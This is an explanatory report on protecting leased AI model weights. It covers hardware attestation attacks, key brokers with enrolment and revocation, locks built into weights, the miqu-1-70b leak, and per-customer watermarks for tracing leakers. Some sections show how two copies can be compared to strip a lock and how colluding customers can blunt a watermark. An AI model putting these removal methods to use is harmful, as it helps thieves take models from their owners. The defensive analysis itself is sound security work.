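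A broker that accepts only the 1,000 enrolled servers would refuse the thief's request. The chip maker's certificate ties the stolen identity key to the second-hand chip, so the thief can't use that key to sign as a different chip. The thief would have to steal the identity key of an enrolled server, such as customer 12's. With that key, the thief could get every model key if the broker gives them all to any enrolled server, but only customer 12's model key if it gives each server only its own customer's key.

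| What the broker accepts | Chips whose stolen identity key would work | Model keys that one stolen identity key obtains |
|---|---|---|
| Any genuine chip | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| Any enrolled chip | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Only the chip named for each model key | 1,000 | 1 |

The identity keys are equally separate in all three rows, so the difference comes entirely from the broker's rule.

The first column of numbers matters even if thefts happen at random. If each chip has a 1 in 100,000 chance a year of losing its identity key, the chance that at least one usable key leaks is

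1 − 0.99999^1,000,000 ≈ 99.995%

when the broker accepts any genuine chip, and

1 − 0.99999^1,000 ≈ 1%

when it accepts only enrolled ones. A determined thief doesn't depend on chance, though. Under the first rule, the thief can buy a server and attack it at home. Under the other two, the thief needs access to a customer's server.

Even under the strictest rule, a thief who has one model key and customer 12's encrypted file can get the weights. Customer 12 already has the file, so it would need only the key.

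### Secret Network: one master key on every machine

Secret Network is a blockchain that keeps the contents of its transactions private. All its validators, the computers that process transactions, have the same master key inside Intel's protected environment. Chuang and colleagues extracted a private key belonging to one machine's Secret Network software and used it, rather than Intel's identity key, to obtain the master key.

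The WireTap researchers had obtained the same master key by the other route. They joined Secret Network's test network with a forged report, and the network sent them the key. Secret Network says the researchers assured it that they had taken nothing from the live network.

The master key had been at risk before. *How Stuff Gets eXposed* warned that attackers could use processor flaws published on 9 August 2022 to extract the key and decrypt every private transaction since the chain began. Secret Network stopped registering new machines on 5 October, 57 days after the flaws were published. Nobody could tell whether someone had already taken the key. The network later introduced a way to rotate it, but earlier data remained encrypted under the original key.

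By the time WireTap became public, Secret Network had rotated the key again, paused admission of new machines and drawn up a list of trusted machines.

| | One Intel server's identity key | Secret Network's master key |
|---|---|---|
| What researchers obtained | The key with which one server signs its reports | The key that all validators share |
| What it opened | Services that accepted any genuine Intel server | All private data encrypted with that key |
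| How to withdraw it | Intel revokes the server's certificate, and every verifier loads the new list | A new master key on every validator |
| How long that took | 12 days for Intel's list, longer for verifiers with an old copy | Done before WireTap's publication, but old data stays under the old key |

Secret Network couldn't simply give each validator a different key, because all validators have to read the same transactions. A model owner has the same problem, since every server running the model has to read the same weights.

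### The chipmakers' position

Intel responded to WireTap and Battering RAM by saying, as it had in 2021, that its memory encryption does not protect against physical attacks of this kind. It did not plan to list them in the public register of security flaws. Intel kept this position after TEE.fail. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD also calls physical attacks out of scope and announces no plans for a fix.

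Chuang and colleagues reply that the chipmakers expect whoever runs the server to keep attackers away from it, but in many applications people use the hardware precisely because they don't want to trust that operator. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, likewise called physical access "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against".

Intel published the limit years before the attacks, so a careful buyer could have known about it. But a company that leases its model to run in a customer's building needs protection in exactly the situation the chipmakers exclude.

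Better hardware is unlikely to close the gap soon. Intel has indicated that it can't repair the memory encryption in existing processors with an update. It offers a stronger mode that gives additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM, but a technical paper it revised in April 2026 still lists only partial confidentiality against physical attacks, even in that mode (Intel, 2026). In September, Sakurai (2026) wrote in *TEE Anchor* that waiting for a robust hardware fix was not realistic. Most changes during 2026 were in how verifiers decide which machines to accept.

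### Accepting only enrolled machines

An ordinary attestation report identifies a genuine chip and the software it runs, but not where the chip is. The Ritual engineer's survey gives the example of Google's cloud. Google publishes the firmware for its confidential virtual machines, so someone could run that firmware in a basement and get a report that looks just like one from a Google data centre. Microsoft's cloud adds its own signature, which shows that the machine is Microsoft's.

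Two designs from 2026 would let any organisation vouch for its own machines. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) describes Intel's version, a signed statement that a particular machine belongs to a named owner. The verifier compares the machine's identifier in the statement with the one in the attestation report. Intel has released tools for creating and checking the statements, but they cover only Intel's processors.

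Sakurai's TEE Anchor does much the same for Intel, AMD and Arm. The organisation reads each chip's permanent identifier from evidence signed by the chip maker, then issues a certificate for it. Someone who steals the identity key of an outside chip can forge a report, but the chip maker's certificate still contains that chip's identifier, which doesn't match any certificate from the organisation. In Sakurai's tests, the extra check took about 5 milliseconds. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) describes an older approach that ties the report to a second security chip certified by the cloud provider. Sakurai cites delays of 300 to 550 milliseconds for reading such a chip.

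Enrolment's great advantage over revocation is that it works even if nobody notices the theft, as long as the stolen key comes from a machine that isn't enrolled. It also depends on the enrolled machines being physically secure, which both designs leave to the organisation. Sakurai explicitly excludes attackers who have physical access to an enrolled machine.

The list also has to be accurate. Suppose a data centre enrols a server for five years, the default in Intel's tool, and sells it after two. If nobody resets the server, its buyer can attack it at home and pass as the data centre for the remaining three years. Intel has no built-in way to revoke an individual statement. Bronk and colleagues recommend shorter periods and a factory reset when a machine changes hands. The reset gives the machine a new identity, which makes the old statement useless.

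A key can also be stolen before its server is enrolled. In *How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform after leaked private PCK*, Elod, a user of Intel's forum, pointed out that an attacker could extract a processor's key months or years before the server is installed, for example if the processor is second-hand, and use it later. An owner who enrols that processor also enrols the thief's copy of the key. Under Intel's scheme, a factory reset at installation should solve this. Sakurai also suggests a reset, but lists identifiers that can be reset as future work for TEE Anchor.

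Blockchain networks have largely accepted the need for enrolment. The Ritual engineer found that every network that published a response to the attacks either already had controls beyond checking for a valid report or added them. Secret Network and several others founded a consortium, also called Proof of Cloud, whose members check that one another's servers are in secure data centres. So far this relies on people inspecting individual machines, which is slow. Enrolment is easier for a model owner, which knows its customers and can record each server when it signs the contract.

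### Giving each chip its own model key

Enrolment determines who may request a key. The owner can also encrypt each customer's copy under a different model key, which the broker releases only to the chip designated for that copy. If a thief steals customer 12's identity key, they can't use it to get the other 999 model keys.

For this to work, the broker has to check the identifier in the signed evidence, not a serial number that the customer types into a form or a label on the case. Google already knows the service tag of every Gemini server, and the technician could record the processors' identifiers while installing the software. The owner would also have to update the record whenever a repair replaces a processor, or the customer's own server would fail the check.

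This limits the damage from the theft before anyone discovers it, as enrolment does. It also lets the owner trace a published model key to one chip, as on phones.

### Revoking the stolen key

Intel's handling of TEE.fail shows how revocation works in the best case. The researchers had built a bot that produced false reports on request, signed with a genuine identity key. Intel revoked the key's certificate and asked verifiers to load a revocation list dated after 2 p.m. Pacific time on 9 November, 12 days after the disclosure. Intel warned that the sample verification tool supplied with the bot contained an older list and would keep accepting the false reports.

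That delay is short compared with the 100 days it took to get the first discs without the stolen AACS keys into shops. But nobody had to detect the theft, because the researchers had told Intel about the attack and published the bot. A criminal would keep quiet, so the certificate would stay valid until someone detected the theft.

A broker could check its records for signs of a stolen identity key. If customer 12's server asks for a model key from Frankfurt and again from Singapore ten minutes later, one of the requests is probably forged. This catches an outsider who is careless about where requests come from. But a customer who stole the key from their own server can send the forged request over that server's network at the usual time, and it will look like an ordinary restart.

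An owner who suspects a theft can remove the chip from its own list of enrolled machines without waiting for Intel. The removal takes effect at the next request if the broker checks the list each time. Sakurai included revocation by the organisation so that the owner could act without Intel. An honest customer whose server's key was stolen then needs a reset or a new processor before the model will start again. If the broker has already sent the thief a model key, revoking the identity key only prevents later releases.

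### Keeping people away from the server

Because the attacks need physical access, a locked and guarded room can stop them even if the processor can't. Secret Network was a little too confident in calling the attack "effectively impossible" in a data centre, since the data centre's own staff can reach the machines and 15 minutes isn't long. Still, an employee would have to bring in equipment, attach it to a running server and leave without anyone asking questions. The Ritual engineer thinks this would be hard to do at the large cloud companies without leaving traces.

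*Attestable Audit* (2026), a design for checking a developer's software without revealing it, draws the general lesson that a party with a reason to cheat shouldn't host the machine. It recommends that a neutral third party host it, such as a cloud provider whose buildings neither side can enter. A model owner could follow this advice by placing its customers' servers in a rented data centre. Each customer could still have a dedicated machine, but those paying to have the model in their own building, or running without a connection, would no longer get that.

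If the server does go to the customer's premises, enrolment does little to stop the customer from stealing the weights. Their server is on the list and its certificate is valid, so the broker will send it a model key. The model's owner can keep the server in a locked cabinet with tamper-evident seals and send its own staff to inspect them, but the inspections have to be frequent. With a visit every six months, a customer who opens the cabinet at a random moment has three months on average before anyone sees the broken seal. The owner would then know whom to sue, but the weights could already have been copied elsewhere.

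## Locks built into the weights, with a different secret for each customer

A lock is meant to make even decrypted weights useless to a thief who lacks its secret. *RBNN*, the lock for selling a model's abilities one at a time, doesn't suit an owner who wants separate secrets, because each new task key requires retraining the model. Several other locks need no retraining, so an owner could practically make a different one for each customer.

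### Deep-Lock: one master key in the device

*Deep-Lock* (Alam, Saha and colleagues, 2020) locks every weight separately. The owner computes a small key for each weight from one master key, XORs the weight with its key, and replaces the result with another value from a fixed table. The device stores the master key in a security chip and reverses these steps for every query, so the unlocked model doesn't stay in memory.

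Three small image classifiers did no better than guessing when given wrong keys. An attacker who retrained the locked models on 10% of the training data also did no better than guessing. The same attack on an earlier lock, HPNN, had restored accuracy to 82.43% on pictures of clothing and 78.53% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes.

Deep-Lock is similar to ordinary encryption of the weights, and the model's owner faces the same choice between one master key for all devices and a separately locked file for each.

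Reusing a master key for a new version of the model is risky because the key for each weight depends only on the master key and the weight's position in the file. A thief who has version 1 in both locked and unlocked form can work out every weight's key and use those keys to unlock version 2 if it is the same size.

### A patch in the corner of the image

*Staining and locking computer vision models without retraining* (Sutton, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a three-part lock that puts the secret in the customer's images instead of the device.

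The detector is a small group of weights that the owner replaces with random numbers. Ordinary images rarely produce a strong response from it. The owner then searches for a small picture that does, called the trigger patch, and the customer pastes it into a corner of every image. The disruptor is a set of random numbers that replaces the original ones in the model's last layer and makes the answers wrong. When the patch is present, the detector's signal cancels the disruptor.

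Suppose a model gives each image a score for "cat" and a score for "dog", and its last layer adds 1 to the cat score and 2 to the dog score. The owner replaces these numbers with 9 and −4, so that almost every image comes out as a cat. The patch produces a signal of strength 2. The owner therefore sets the last layer to add −4 times the signal to the cat score and 3 times the signal to the dog score. With the patch, the layer adds the original numbers again:

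cat: 9 + 2 × (−4) = 1

dog: −4 + 2 × 3 = 2

Without the patch the signal is zero, and the 9 and −4 remain.

This version doesn't suit models that locate objects in an image, because the part of the model examining one corner may receive no signal from a patch in another. For these models, Sutton and colleagues use a component that averages the detector's response over the whole image and passes the result to every part.

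To make a lock for another customer, the owner draws a new random detector and disruptor and searches for a new patch. This changes a small share of the weights and requires no training data. The owner can therefore maintain one base model and add each customer's lock just before delivery. Retraining would cost more and could also change the model's behaviour without anyone noticing.

Two customers are very unlikely to get matching locks by accident. On a scale where two identical detectors score 1 and unrelated ones score about 0, Sutton and colleagues put the chance that two random detectors of d weights score above θ at less than

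exp(−dθ² / 2)

For a detector of 576 weights and a score of 0.5, that is e^−72, or about 5 in 10^32. Even among 1,000 customers, who form 499,500 pairs, the chance of any such match is negligible.

Sutton and colleagues tested the lock on two image classifiers and two object detectors, averaging over 40 or 50 random detectors for each position in the model. They plot the accuracies of the locked and unlocked models but don't state the numbers. They judge the lock effective and report that the unlocked models performed close to the originals in every case. They attribute the remaining gaps, such as the one in the object detector Faster-RCNN, to a disruptor that the signal did not fully cancel.

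A leaked patch unlocks only the copy the owner made it for. But the patch is in every image the customer submits, so an attacker who can read the server's memory while the model runs can copy the patch along with the weights. The lock helps more against a thief who gets only the stored file.

Sutton and colleagues accept that no lock is secure once its key leaks. They suggest that the owner watch for unusual patterns of use, as banks do, and replace the compromised lock. Monitoring works if the customer's queries pass through the owner's systems, but not if a thief runs the model on a private computer.

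### Comparing two customers' copies

Sutton and colleagues also tested whether the detector survives further training and pruning, which removes unimportant weights, by measuring how much its response to the patch changed. The results show that ordinary maintenance is unlikely to break the lock, but not how much accuracy a determined thief could recover. They did not test an attacker with copies from two customers.

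Such an attacker could compare the two copies. Both come from the same base model, so any weights that differ belong to one of the locks. Sutton and colleagues consider it a significant challenge to find a lock among the weights, even one that is only mildly hidden, but comparing the copies would reveal it at once.

Removing the simplest version of the lock is then a matter of school algebra. Suppose the second customer's copy has the disruptor −5 and 8, and its last layer adds 2 times the signal to the cat score and −2 times the signal to the dog score. The attacker has neither patch, so the two signal strengths, x and y, are unknown. But both copies must give the same original numbers when unlocked:

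cat: 9 − 4x = −5 + 2y

dog: −4 + 3x = 8 − 2y

The solution is x = 2 and y = 3, which recovers the original values, 1 and 2. A real classifier with 1,000 classes gives 1,000 equations for the same two unknowns. As with HDCP, the calculations that use the secrets are related even though the secrets themselves are independent.

Sutton and colleagues point out that a thief who has one copy and has found the lock by other means still can't restore the original numbers without the signal strength. But the signal strength is a single number, so the thief can try different values until the model classifies a few test images correctly. They present the single lock as a building block and advise owners to combine and hide several. This makes the algebra harder, but comparing two copies would still reveal where the locks are unless the owner also makes many harmless changes elsewhere.

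### AdaLoc: a key made of the model's own weights

Owners often train a model further after delivering it, and this can break a lock. *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes AdaLoc, a lock designed to survive such updates. The owner ranks the model's units by the total size of their weights and uses the weights of the top 5% as the key. The locked copy has zeros in place of these weights, and restoring them unlocks it. When the owner later trains the model for a new task, only the key changes and the other 95% stays frozen, so the training can't accidentally repair the locked copy.

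In the main comparison, the researchers locked an image model trained on handwritten digits and then adapted it to CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. Random guessing on CIFAR-100 is right 1% of the time.

| Lock | Accuracy with the key | Accuracy without the key |
|---|---|---|
| AdvParams | 87.35% | 87.01% |
| NNSplitter | 87.35% | 86.20% |
| CoreLocker | 87.35% | 76.26% |
| AdaLoc | 88.88% | 1.02% |

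The three earlier locks worked before the update. Without the key, accuracy on the original digits was between 10.00% and 10.62%, where guessing gives 10%. The large difference on CIFAR-100 therefore shows how well each lock still works after an update, not how well it protects a model that never changes.

Wang and colleagues also gave an attacker up to 20% of the training data to repair the locked model. The attacker reached at most 6.1% accuracy on CIFAR-100, compared with 88.88% for authorised users, and 26.6% on CIFAR-10, compared with 91.26%. All the models in the paper classify images or text, and the researchers warn that the results may differ for models that generate text.

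### Why AdaLoc's copies share a key

AdaLoc always picks the model's largest units as the key, with no randomness, so two copies of the same base model get the same key. For example, if a tiny model has the weights 1, 9, 2, −8 and 3, and the key is the two weights largest in absolute value, every customer's locked copy has the weights 1, 0, 2, 0 and 3. Every customer's key then restores 9 in the second place and −8 in the fourth, so a key that leaks from one customer unlocks all the copies.

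The owner could make the keys differ by training the model further for each customer. This training changes only the keys, so every customer still has the same locked copy. If hospital A's key leaks, anyone with hospital B's locked copy can insert that key and get hospital A's model. Hospital B's version stays secret as long as its key stays secret, so separate keys again protect only what differs between customers.

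Another way is to choose the units partly at random. Wang and colleagues tested keys containing 5% of the units, drawn from the top-ranked 10% or 15%, to allow for systems that can't rank units exactly. The loss of accuracy depended on the model. On CIFAR-100, one model's accuracy fell from 88.88% to 80.94% when the key came from the top 10%, while another's fell only from 90.17% to 90.06%.

If an owner used this method to give each customer a different key, the locked copies would reveal parts of one another's keys. As Wang and colleagues note, anyone can see which weights are missing, because they are zero. A thief with two locked copies can fill the gaps in one with weights from the other, except where both have a gap. When each key contains a random half of the top 10%, a quarter of that 10% is missing from both copies on average. After comparing n copies, the thief still lacks

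10% × (1/2)^n

of the units. That is 2.5% with two copies, 1.25% with three and about 0.01% with ten. The thief needs no key for this, only the locked files, which AdaLoc's design assumes may leak. Nobody has tested how well a model works with 2.5% of its largest units missing, but with enough copies the thief has practically the whole model.

AdaLoc's key is also large. For a 4 GB model, a key made up of 5% of the weights is about 200 MB, compared with 32 bytes for an ordinary model key. A thief would have more trouble passing it around, but the owner has to deliver it securely to every customer and keep it in protected memory. According to Wang and colleagues, an app typically has about 10 MB of protected memory available.

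The AdaLoc paper recommends a new key after each update, so that an old one doesn't unlock later versions. It leaves to future work how to rotate and revoke keys after a theft, and how to split a key so that the scheme tolerates customers who collude. Revocation is difficult because the frozen weights stay the same, so an old key still fits every new locked copy and turns it back into the old version. To prevent this, the owner would have to change the frozen weights too, which would give up AdaLoc's main advantage.

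### Different user keys for the same lock

In *A Model Obfuscation and Controllable Authorization Scheme for Deep Learning as a Service*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2026) give every user a different key. Their lock, KeyObf, multiplies some of the model's weights by a number such as 0.1, so a later step has to multiply by 10 to restore the right values. The owner splits that 10 into two factors, say 2.5 and 4, and stores only the 2.5 in the model. An authorised user's key and credential supply the 4.

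The owner derives each user's key from a master key, a random value and the user's identifier, and can add users without changing the model. But since all users run the same locked model, every key must lead to the same missing factors. A user who extracts and publishes those factors unlocks the model for everyone. *Tessera* has a similar arrangement, in which each chip unwraps the same model key with its own private key.

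Song and colleagues assume that authorised users don't share their keys. They do consider an intruder who has no key and bypasses the credential check, and they simulate searches for the missing factors.

*Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) describes a lock based on digital signatures. Each user signs part of the query with a secret key, and a verifier built into the model turns the output into garbage if the signature is wrong. A thief who copies the file doesn't get the users' signing keys, because the verifier can check signatures without them. But the weights behind the verifier are the same for everyone, and a thief who can edit the file may be able to remove the verifier.

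### PARDEF: rotation for a model that works without its key

*Toward a Generalized Defense Across Sparse, Continuous, and Structured Parameter Attacks* (Duan, Bai and Yang, 2026) gives the most detailed plan for changing keys. Its system, PARDEF, guards against tampering, in which an attacker alters a few stored weights to make the model fail.

The secret is a set of permutations and scalings. A permutation reorders the channels, which are the separate signals that pass from one layer to the next. A scaling multiplies a channel by a positive number, and the next layer divides by the same number.

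For example, suppose a layer produces the signals 2 and 3, and the next layer computes 4 × 2 + 5 × 3 = 23. The owner swaps the two channels, then multiplies the new first one by 2 and the new second one by 10. The signals become 6 and 20. In the next layer, the owner swaps the weights as well and divides them by 2 and 10, which gives 2.5 and 0.4. The result doesn't change:

2.5 × 6 + 0.4 × 20 = 23

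A model rearranged by PARDEF computes the same function as the original without any key, so a thief who copies it can run it. PARDEF is therefore not a lock in the sense used here. Its secret only hides the position of each channel from an attacker who wants to damage a particular one. A layer with 64 channels has more than 10^89 possible orders, but Duan and colleagues do not claim that the arrangement is cryptographically secret.

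The owner can draw a new set of permutations and scalings for each deployment, or for each pair of model and device. For the models in the paper, each set takes up between tens of kilobytes and just under a megabyte. If one set leaks, an attacker can target that deployment's sensitive channels, but the channels are arranged differently in the other deployments. An attacker with two copies might still be able to match their channels, since a channel responds to the same images regardless of its position or scaling. Duan and colleagues did not test this.

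To rotate the secret, a protected environment would

1. use the old set to undo the permutations and scalings, which recovers the original arrangement;
2. draw a new random set;
3. rearrange the model with it;
4. encode the weights again with the error-correcting code that PARDEF uses to detect and repair altered bits.

None of these steps involves training. PARDEF stores weights rounded to 8 bits, so repeated rotations could add small rounding errors. An owner who keeps the unrounded weights can avoid this by starting each rotation from them.

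To allow revocation, each model file carries a tag with the version of its key. The device checks the tag when it loads the model and refuses any file with an outdated one, so an attacker can't put back an old file whose arrangement has leaked. But a thief's own computer can skip this check.

The experiments test the protection against tampering. On a small CIFAR-10 classifier, an attack on whole groups of channels caused errors on 18.4% of the images the model had previously classified correctly, compared with 67.6% without the secret rearrangement. Attackers who designed their method around all of PARDEF's defences reached 60.47%, compared with 93.41% for a similar attack on an unprotected model. The rearrangement therefore helps, but much less against an attacker who expects it. The paper describes rotation, version tags and separate secrets for each device, but doesn't test any of them.

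### Locks tied to a type of chip

A lock can also use a property of the hardware as its secret. In *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware*, Clifford, Saravanan and colleagues (2024) scramble the weights with a fingerprint that the graphics chip produces each time it loads the model. One fingerprint is the number of clock cycles the chip takes to add numbers repeatedly, and another comes from its rounding errors.

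Neither the clock fingerprint nor the rounding fingerprint distinguishes one customer from another. NVIDIA's RTX 3090 and RTX A6000 gave the same clock fingerprint, as did its RTX 2080 Ti and RTX 8000. The rounding fingerprint was the same on different chips of one model running the same version of the AI software. A thief can therefore unlock the weights by buying the same type of chip. The clock fingerprint is also at most 20 bits long, so there are at most about a million possibilities to try.

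The owner can't replace a leaked clock fingerprint, because it is part of the chip's design. A software update changes the rounding fingerprint, but it does so for honest customers too, and the owner then has to scramble the weights again.

Clifford and colleagues suggest a third fingerprint, based on the state of the chip's memory when it switches on. This is a physical unclonable function, as in *RBNN*, and could identify a single device. They state that none of their locks provides security on its own, and they exclude attackers with physical access to the authorised hardware. Every customer with its own server has that access.

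### What it costs to replace a lock

The table leaves out PARDEF because its secret doesn't unlock anything. The last column is inferred from how each lock works, since none of these researchers tried replacing a lock after a theft.

| | Can each customer have a different secret? | What one leaked secret opens | What the owner has to replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep-Lock | Yes, with a separate file for each | Every copy locked with that master key | The key and the whole file |
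| Sutton and colleagues' lock | Yes | One customer's copy | A small share of the weights, and the patch |
| AdaLoc | Not from one base model, unless the owner makes the keys differ | Every copy of that version | The key, and the frozen weights if the old version must stop working |
| KeyObf | Different user keys, but the same missing factors | The model shared by all users | The locked model and every user's credential |
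| Clock fingerprint | No | Every copy for that type of chip | The choice of fingerprint, then the whole file |

For a 4 GB model and 1,000 customers, sending each customer a new file means 4 TB of downloads, and sending each a new AdaLoc key means about 200 GB. Sutton and colleagues' lock would need far less, since most of the weights stay the same. In every case, copies a thief already has still work with the old secret.

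A thief who has both a locked copy and its secret has a working model, and can usually remove the lock permanently. With AdaLoc, the thief writes the missing weights back into the file. With the patch lock, the thief measures the detector's signal once, puts the original numbers back into the last layer and no longer needs the patch. The tests of Deep-Lock, AdaLoc and KeyObf cover only thieves who don't have the secret. Every customer has the secret, or a device that contains it, so a lock gives little protection against a customer who decides to leak the model.

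Replacing a lock can even help the thief. Suppose a customer's patch leaks, and the owner sends that customer the same base model with a new lock. Anyone who gets both files has two differently locked copies of the same weights, and can compare them as if they came from two customers. The owner can avoid this by changing the lock only when a retrained version is ready, because almost every weight will then differ between the two files.

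## The miqu leak and marked copies: finding the customer who leaked

In January 2024 somebody posted a language model called miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. It belonged to Mistral, a French AI company that had given it to a few early customers. The files were not encrypted, so anyone who downloaded them could run the model, and Mistral had no key to revoke. But Mistral's chief executive said the model had a watermark. If each customer's copy has a different watermark, the developer can trace a leaked copy to the customer who received it.

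### Mistral's leaked model

VentureBeat dates the upload to about 28 January. The same day, an anonymous user posted a link on the forum 4chan, and people who tried the model found that it came close to GPT-4, then the leading language model, on one benchmark. On 31 January, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, wrote on X that an employee of an early-access customer had "leaked a quantised (and watermarked) version of an old model" (reproduced in TechBriefly, 2024). Quantising a model rounds its weights so that it fits on smaller machines. Mistral had trained the model from Meta's open model Llama 2 to start work quickly with selected customers.

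Mistral seemed to have no plans to remove the files, according to The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*. Mensch only proposed an edit to the model's page, under the title *Might consider attribution*. Removing the files would have achieved little. When one user asked for their removal in Hugging Face's *Ethical issue(s)*, another promised to upload the model again. About a year later, miqudev's page for *miqu-1-70b* still offered all three files, which ranged from 25.5 to 48.8 GB.

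By then other people had built on the leak. A user called 152334H converted it to a format that is easier to train further and released the result as *miqu-1-70b-sf*. That page lists 25 models that others made by further training and 50 made by merging, although 152334H had added a licence that forbids merging. One of them, wolfram's *miqu-1-103b-GGUF*, is a larger model made by repeating some of the leaked model's layers.

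Mensch did not say whether each customer's copy had a different mark, how the mark worked, or whether it led Mistral to the leaker. Mistral knew within about three days that the leaker worked for an early-access customer, which would fit a customer mark. But it had few such customers and may have just asked them. The leak is therefore weak evidence that marking copies helps find leakers, though it does show that nobody could withdraw the leaked weights.

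### Secret questions and answers

A thief may offer a stolen model only as an online service, so it helps if the owner can read the mark without having the file. One method, published in 2025, does this with secret pairs of questions and answers:

1. The owner writes a large set of unusual questions and gives each one an answer that is plausible but that the model would be unlikely to choose.
2. For each customer, the owner includes each pair at random with probability p, and records which pairs that customer gets.
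3. The owner trains the customer's copy to give the secret answers to its own pairs.
4. When a suspicious model appears, the owner asks it all the questions and compares the secret answers it gives with each customer's list.

The method's developers put 24,576 pairs into Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion learned numbers, without degrading its performance. Earlier methods managed about a hundredth as many. The pairs also persisted after further training on ordinary data. The owner needs many pairs because a thief can block any question the owner has revealed as evidence, so the next case requires others.

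Each marked copy has different weights, so the owner has to encrypt a separate file for every customer. An owner who already does this can add marks without extra downloads, but has to run the marking training once per customer.

### Two customers who pool their copies

Suppose the owner has 1,024 pairs and uses p = 1/2, so each customer's copy contains about 512 of them. Two customers send every question to both of their copies and suppress the answer whenever the copies disagree.

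The chance that both copies contain a given pair is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, so the copies share about 256 pairs. About 512 pairs are in only one of the copies, and the leakers suppress those. The leakers can't detect the shared pairs, because both copies give the same answer to them, as they do to most ordinary questions.

The owner asks all 1,024 questions and gets about 256 secret answers. Both leakers have all 256 pairs on their lists. An innocent customer has each of them with probability 1/2, which gives an average of 128 and a standard deviation of

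√(256 × 1/2 × 1/2) = 8

Most innocent customers therefore have between 112 and 144 of the pairs. The leakers have all 256, which is 16 standard deviations above the average. The chance that a particular innocent customer has all 256 is 1 in 2^256, or about 1 in 10^77.

### Why larger groups need more pairs

Each additional customer in the group halves the number of shared pairs. Three leakers share about 128 of the 1,024, five share 32 and ten share only one. That pair is also in half of the innocent customers' copies, so it is useless as evidence.

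Suppose the owner has 1,000 customers and accepts a 1 in 1,000 chance that some innocent customer has every pair that still responds. About 20 such pairs are enough, because 1,000 × (1/2)^20 is about 0.001. If c customers leak together, the owner therefore needs to start with about 20 × 2^c pairs.

If the owner used p = 0.9 instead, even ten copies would have about a third of their pairs in common. But the ten leakers could then return whichever answer most of their copies give. Nearly every pair would respond, and an innocent customer's copy would contain about 90% of them, the same as a leaker's.

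A Tardos code, devised by the mathematician Gábor Tardos, avoids this by using a different secret probability for each position in the mark. The owner then gives each customer a score. *BlackCATT* (Rodríguez-Lois, Brau and colleagues, 2026) uses a version in which a customer whose assigned answer matches the suspicious model's gains √((1 − p)/p) points, where p is the probability of that answer. A customer with a different answer loses √(p/(1 − p)) points.

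If an answer has p = 0.1, a match earns 3 points and a mismatch costs a third of a point. An innocent customer's average change is

0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 1/3 = 0

The average is zero for every other value of p too, so innocent customers' scores stay around zero while at least one leaker's tends to rise. This holds whatever rule the leakers use to choose among their own copies' answers.

Karim, Raichur and colleagues (2026), in *ZK-Trace*, give a planning estimate for the length of such a code. If the owner can read the mark without errors, it is

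(π²/2) × c² × ln(N/ε)

where N is the number of customers and ε is the accepted chance of naming an innocent one. The table uses 1,000 customers and an ε of 1 in 1,000.

| Customers who pool their copies | Pairs needed with p = 1/2, if they suppress disagreements | Positions needed in a Tardos code |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80 | about 270 |
| 5 | 640 | about 1,700 |
| 10 | 20,480 | about 6,800 |

The Tardos code is longer for small groups but grows much more slowly. Either would fit within the 24,576 pairs that the 2025 method put into one model.

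### BlackCATT: what averaging does to a mark

The leakers in these examples run several copies side by side. They would need less compute if they averaged the copies' weights and ran the result as a single model. The average of two neural networks often answers a secret question in a way that neither original would, and the code can't use such an answer to trace the leakers.

Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues demonstrated this on image classifiers. They used federated learning, in which several organisations train a shared model on their own data and a central server combines the results. The server sent each of 20 participants a copy with its own set of labels for the same 250 secret images. With ordinary marks, the server could identify a participant who leaked alone, but failed when two participants averaged their copies. The averaged model still classified normal images well.

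During training, BlackCATT prepares for copies to be averaged later. While marking one copy, the server averages it with up to five others, one at a time, and trains it so that each average still gives a label belonging to one of the two copies. The server also adjusts the secret images so that smaller differences between copies produce different labels.

The researchers tested 100 random groups of leakers in each setting. The table gives the share of leaks for which the server identified nobody. The early version is from round 250 of 1,500.

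| | VGG16 on CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Final version, two leakers | 0% | 0% |
| Final version, five leakers | 54% | 0% |
| Early version, two leakers, newest secret images | 100% | 72% |
| Early version, two leakers, secret images from the same round | 63% | 8% |

The early versions were only about one percentage point less accurate than the final ones, so a leaker loses little accuracy by stealing one. An owner should therefore keep the old secret images after updating a model, although for VGG16 even the old images failed to detect most leaks of early versions.

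The server named no innocent participant when the researchers set the accepted chance of a false accusation at one in a million. To measure the error rate, they raised the limit to 10%, and the server then named the wrong participant in at most 4.2% of cases.

### ZK-Trace: 712 of 720 pairs

Karim and colleagues designed ZK-Trace for stations that detect jamming of satellite navigation. An attacker with a leaked detector could find out which kinds of jamming it misses. The researchers simulated ten stations by splitting recordings from one measurement campaign, and repeated the tests on CIFAR-10.

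Each station's copy carries a secret 512-bit Tardos code, spread across the numbers that rescale signals inside the network. The owner needs the leaked file to read this mark. In each of 16 training runs with ten stations, the researchers tested every single copy and the average of every pair, for a total of 160 single copies and 720 averaged pairs. ZK-Trace identified the source of all 160 single copies and at least one leaker in 712 of the pairs, and it named no innocent station. All eight misses were on CIFAR-10.

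The researchers designed this mark for two leakers, and its accuracy fell quickly with larger groups. In a separate test with a simpler decision rule, it traced 95% of groups of three on the satellite data and 75% on CIFAR-10. For groups of eight, the figures were 15% and 0%. A second mark, which the owner reads from the network's internal response to 2,048 test inputs, traced every group of five in the same test.

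The first mark lowered the copies' accuracy by about 4.5 percentage points and the second by 4.8 to 6.1, enough for a paying customer to notice. The secret pairs in Llama-3.1-8B did not cause a similar drop, but the models and tests differ too much to compare the results directly.

### From small classifiers to language models

Both research groups used ResNet-18, which has about 11 million learned numbers, to classify images of 32 by 32 pixels. Miqu has about 70 billion learned numbers, roughly 6,000 times as many. Larger models have more room for marks, but miqu writes free text instead of just picking a label. Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues tested only classifiers and expect that generative models would need an additional component to turn their answers into labels.

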